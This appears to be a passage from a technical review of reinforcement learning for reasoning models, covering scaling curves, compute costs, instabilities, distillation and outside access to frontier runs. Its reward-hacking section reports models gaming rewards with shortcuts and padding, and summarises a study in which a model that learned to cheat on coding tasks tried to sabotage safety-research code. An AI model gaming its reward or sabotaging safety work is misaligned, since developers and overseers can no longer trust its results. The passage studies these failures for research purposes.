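Choosing the wrong curve would still have given a poor prediction. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law, the usual choice for pretraining, to the same data, it gave a ceiling of 100%. The S-shaped curve gave 64.5%, and the run levelled off at about 65%. But they cite this run to justify their choice of curve, so it tests the shape less strongly than a new model or a new set of problems would.

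The method also takes more compute than most academic runs use. The fits leave out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, roughly one pass through the training problems, because scores rise too quickly then to follow the curve. By comparison, SimpleRL-Zoo's 7-billion-parameter run took 240 H100-hours in total. A smaller set of problems might shorten the early phase, but the study doesn't test this. To compare design choices, the group used 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours per run, which would take about three weeks on an eight-GPU server.

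The model had also had supervised fine-tuning on written reasoning before the reinforcement learning, so the study provides little evidence about the start of zero RL, when a base model may still be learning to produce readable answers.

### Choices that moved the ceiling

Three repeated runs gave ceilings within 0.015 of each other, and the group treats differences of up to 0.02 as noise. Several changes shifted the ceiling by more than that.

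| Change | Ceiling before | Ceiling after |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic in the model's last layer | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Answer limit of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 0.610 | 0.645 |
| Batch size of 2,048 instead of 768 | 0.610 | 0.645 |
| Llama 4 Scout instead of the 8-billion-parameter model | 0.610 | 0.710 |

The extra precision helps because it reduces the mismatch between the generating and training engines. The group also compared update formulas on a simple baseline, where MiniMax's CISPO reached a much higher ceiling than ByteDance's formula. Ordinary clipping can remove a token's influence on the update once its importance ratio moves too far from 1, while CISPO limits the ratio but still trains on the token.

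The same changes mattered much less in the finished recipe, called ScaleRL. The group removed one component at a time and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. All the versions had about the same ceiling and differed mainly in how fast they approached it. Going back to ByteDance's formula, for example, lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77. The precision change made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model in this test but helped Scout. A component that seems unnecessary in a small ablation can therefore still matter for a larger model.

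A choice that raises the pass rate a run can eventually reach can also give worse results early in training. The table uses the published parameters for the two answer limits and assumes both runs start from a pass rate of 30%.

| GPU-hours | Limit of 14,000 tokens | Limit of 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 52% | 34% |
| 16,000 | 60% | 53% |
| 35,000 | 61% | 61% |
| 100,000 | 61% | 64% |

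A group that stopped after 16,000 GPU-hours and compared scores would wrongly choose the shorter limit. Fitting the curve is meant to prevent this mistake, but the fit is reliable only if the slower run has trained for long enough.

The study also helps explain an earlier small-scale result. SimpleRL-Zoo found that 32 answers per question gave better accuracy than 8, but the larger groups also used four times as many answers per iteration. Khatri and colleagues kept the total number of answers fixed and varied the group size from 8 to 32, which left the curves almost unchanged. SimpleRL-Zoo's gain may therefore have come mostly from the extra answers, though the two studies used different models.

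### Failures that appear only in longer runs

The curve can predict a run only if training remains stable. In Khatri's tests, a recipe modelled on DeepSeek's GRPO became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, and the group's own starting recipe failed after about 3,500. In both cases, more and more answers were reaching the length limit. Training usually broke down when the limit cut off 10 to 15% of answers, and it didn't recover by itself.

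A run of a few hundred GPU-hours with either recipe would have ended before the failure. But the share of cut-off answers is easy to track, so even a short run can show a warning sign.

With GSPO, an update formula from the Qwen team, some runs suddenly lost accuracy. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) solved the problem for the 8-billion-parameter model, but repeated restarts didn't solve it for the larger Scout model. A group that had tested only the smaller model would have concluded that restarting was enough.

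### Jumps in length and accuracy

R1-Zero's accuracy jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the limit on answer length. A curve fitted to the earlier steps could not have predicted this, because such a prediction holds only if the settings stay the same. The jump fits Khatri's finding that longer answers raise the highest accuracy that training can reach.

A small run can test a higher limit on answer length only if its answers already come close to the old limit. If answers average 1,000 tokens and almost none reach the limit, doubling it will hardly change anything. R1-Zero took many thousands of training steps to produce answers long enough for a higher limit to matter.

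Open-Reasoner-Zero's training also sped up suddenly around step 680, with no reported change in settings. The reward began to rise faster, as did the average length of all answers and of correct answers containing phrases such as "wait," or "recheck". Hu and colleagues found more pronounced reflection in answers from after this point than in earlier ones, but did not determine the cause of the speedup.

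SimpleRL-Zoo's runs used the same number of answers per iteration and would have needed to be nearly seven times as long to reach this point. Hu's group saw similar jumps on test problems with its 7-billion-parameter model. A small model can therefore change suddenly if training lasts long enough, and a university with several thousand GPU-hours could look for such changes. It would need to repeat the run to find out whether the jump always comes at about the same step.

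### DeepSeek's failures with smaller models

DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1*, neither made meaningful progress on the AIME, and their answers got longer but became repetitive. The method worked on models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters, and DeepSeek advises researchers who want to test it to use sufficiently large models.

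The same supplement describes a 7-billion-parameter model that did learn. DeepSeek trained Qwen2-Math-7B for about 10,000 updates, and it scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the version that Qwen's developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. The base model came out in August 2024, before OpenAI's o1, so it can't have learned from the answers of publicly released reasoning models. Size alone therefore doesn't explain the earlier failures, and pretraining on mathematics probably made the difference.

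The choice of test matters as well. Hu's group trained four sizes of the same model family:

| Parameters | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 1.0% | 0.2% | 31.0% |
| 1.5 billion | 3.5% | 1.0% | 58.0% |
| 7 billion | 17.9% | 15.6% | 81.4% |
| 32 billion | 48.1% | 36.0% | 92.2% |

Judged by AIME scores alone, the two smallest models seem to have learned almost nothing. MATH500 contains many easier problems, so it can show differences between training methods at model sizes where the AIME can't. DeepSeek used the AIME as its main test, so it could have missed progress on easier problems.

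### Distillation on smaller models

The method that works best for a small model may not be the best for a large one. When DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B with each method, distillation from R1 beat zero RL by 25.6 points on the AIME, 7 on GPQA Diamond and 17 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. DeepSeek concluded that reinforcement learning on smaller models takes enormous compute and may still do worse than distillation.

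Distillation probably took much less compute too. Two or three passes through DeepSeek's 800,000 examples with a 32-billion-parameter model would take roughly 1,200 to 1,700 H100-hours at 40% of peak speed, compared with an estimated 31,000 to 55,000 for Open-Reasoner-Zero.

For a university that wants a good small reasoning model, distillation is the obvious choice. A developer that has the strongest model has no stronger one to distill from, and DeepSeek argues that further progress may require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. The comparison gave each model only one kind of training. DeepSeek expected reinforcement learning to improve the distilled models substantially but left that test to other researchers.

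### Zero RL with a trillion parameters

*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao et al., 2026) compared zero RL on two base models from Ant Group. The larger has a trillion parameters and uses 63 billion per token, and the smaller has 104 billion and uses 7.4 billion. The larger model scored 89.1% on the 2024 AIME after 3,600 training steps, and the smaller scored 71.7% after 5,200.

Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models learn more from each sample, but assuming answers of equal length, each step of the larger model's training takes 8.5 times as much compute. Its 3,600 steps therefore took about six times as much compute as the smaller model's 5,200. The larger model reached a higher score, but the comparison doesn't show which model a group should train with a fixed amount of compute. In Khatri's study, though, Scout overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of that model's compute.

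The Ring-Zero experiments ran on 320 H200s, which supply 7,680 GPU-hours a day. At that rate, a run would pass R1-Zero's 101,000 GPU-hours in about two weeks. The hardware description doesn't include a running time, so the total GPU-hours are uncertain. Regardless of running time, a university server with eight H200s could not hold the model, because a trillion parameters take up about 2,000 gigabytes in 16-bit precision and the server has 1,128 gigabytes of memory.

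Tang's group lists five behaviours that the trillion-parameter model developed without a specific reward for them:

- **Human-sounding remarks.** The model swore at its mistakes or praised its own ideas. The group traces this to forum discussions in the pretraining data.
- **Structured answers.** It divided its reasoning into numbered steps.
- **Self-verification.** It checked intermediate results and substituted final answers back into the problem.
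- **Parallel reasoning.** It tried several approaches to a problem and compared the results.
- **"Context anxiety".** It gave up on long reasoning as it approached the length limit and guessed.

The group had to add a hand-designed reward to get the 104-billion-parameter model to structure and verify its answers. The group takes the difference as evidence that scale makes such rewards unnecessary.

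Smaller runs had already shown some of these behaviours, though. In SimpleRL-Zoo, Mistral-Small-24B learned to check its work when rewarded only for correctness. R1-Zero had explored alternative approaches and written in a human-sounding tone. The Ring-Zero paper illustrates the five behaviours mainly with examples and doesn't measure how common each was in the base models. The larger model didn't need the extra reward, but either its size or differences in pretraining could explain that.

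The run is also relevant to the dispute over whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities. The share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose early in training and then levelled off, while accuracy on a single attempt kept improving. A study's conclusion may therefore depend on when in training it compares models.

### Where advice from different runs conflicts

Open-Reasoner-Zero favoured removing the penalty for drifting from a reference model, based on tests with a 7-billion-parameter model. When Tang's group removed the penalty from its 104-billion-parameter model, training collapsed. But Open-Reasoner-Zero made one policy update per batch, always on fresh answers, while Tang's group made several and used a formula that strengthens unlikely tokens. Either difference could make the penalty necessary, so model size may not explain the collapse. Tang's group later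 dropped the penalty for the trillion-parameter model too, after retraining the base model on shortened answers from the first stage.

Even the larger studies disagree about whether CISPO is stable. Khatri's group recommends it partly because it was stable, whereas Tang's group found that it learned fastest but was the most likely of four methods to become unstable. One group started from a fine-tuned model and the other from a base model, which may matter more than the number of GPU-hours.

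Both studies support higher precision in the last layer, and MiniMax had already found the same problem. Agreement across different models and training systems is better evidence than one very large run that a finding will carry over.

Tang's group ran all of its ablations on its smaller model because it had limited compute. The group therefore had to assume that the findings would hold for its trillion-parameter model. Even the smaller model was larger than most universities could train.

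### Reward hacking

Even very small runs can produce simple forms of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. In Prakash and Buvanesh's graph experiments, the shortcut of trying two branches and then answering earned full reward in training but failed on larger puzzles. Hu's group also reports from early experiments that complicated rewards weren't needed and could leave room for hacking.

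Tang's group found a similar gap in the format rule for a larger run. The group first rewarded its 104-billion-parameter model for marking where its reasoning began and ended, but didn't require it to stop after the answer. The model added long stretches of garbled text, and its answers grew longer while the reward stayed flat. The group fixed this by giving credit only to answers that ended properly.

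The reward could also explain "context anxiety". Under the final rules, a complete answer in the right format earns one point even if it is wrong, and a correct result earns another. An answer cut off by the limit earns nothing, so guessing near the limit always scores higher than running out of space. The same rule would also reward guessing in a small model, so a university could test how the length limit affects guessing without a trillion-parameter model.

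More training gives a model more chances to find a flaw in the reward. If a model produces a certain hack once in a million answers on average, SimpleRL-Zoo's 819,200 rollouts would have a 56% chance of including it at least once, and R1-Zero's 5.3 million would have a chance above 99%. Once a hack has been rewarded, training can make it more common. A stronger model might also try the hack more often from the start, for example because it can infer how the testing program works. A short run can therefore reveal a real flaw, but finding no hacking in one is only weak evidence that the reward is safe.

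DeepSeek used rewards based on human preferences only for the last 400 steps of R1's reinforcement learning, because it had found that more steps with those rewards could lead to reward hacking. But it trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps on mathematics, where a program could check the answers.

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) gave a pretrained model information about possible hacks, then trained it on programming environments from the company's own training. The model learned to cheat on the tasks. It also behaved badly in unrelated tests, including by trying to sabotage code used for safety research.

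An outside group could repeat this design with an open model and its own flawed programming tasks. If the bad behaviour spread in the same way, that would be good evidence that the effect isn't specific to Anthropic's models. A failure to replicate would be hard to interpret, because the model's size, its pretraining and the tasks would all differ from the original.

### Do outsiders need access to frontier runs?

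Researchers outside the large companies have good reasons to want experiments at frontier scale. Some failures appear only after thousands of GPU-hours, and a remedy can stop working on a larger model, as Scout's failed restarts show. When a small run doesn't reproduce a developer's finding, outsiders can't tell whether the finding was wrong or the run was too small. Only developers can settle such questions, so the public has to rely on the companies' own accounts of their training. Khatri's group similarly complains that research on methods depends on large experiments, which sidelines most academics.

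The opposing case is that most research questions concern causes, and small experiments are better for finding causes because researchers can repeat them. Comparing two versions of SimpleRL-Zoo's 7-billion-parameter recipe, with 24 runs of each, would take about a ninth of the GPU-hours of one run like R1-Zero's. That single run couldn't show whether a different setting would have changed the result. Teams with far more hardware also use smaller models to choose their settings, as Khatri's and Tang's did.

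Outsiders can also study a large run without repeating it. If a developer released checkpoints from different stages of training, a university could test when a behaviour appeared. Khatri's evaluation takes 16,000 answers per checkpoint. At the rates of SimpleRL-Zoo's training runs, that would take about 5 H100-hours for a 7-billion-parameter model and 45 for a 32-billion-parameter model, although longer answers would take more. A group could also continue training from a late checkpoint, as NVIDIA did with BroRL.

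If developers shared their training environments, outsiders could look for flaws in the tasks and scoring programs and train small models on them to see which flaws the models exploit. A small model might miss flaws that a stronger one would exploit, so developers would still have to check their own models' answers.

Some questions about scale require more training, even with access to checkpoints and environments. To find out whether another reward would have prevented a failure in a frontier model, researchers would have to train that model again, at least from the point where the failure began. But many disputes are about what happened in a developer's past training run. To settle those, outsiders need the run's checkpoints, sampled answers and rewards more than hundreds of millions of GPU-hours.
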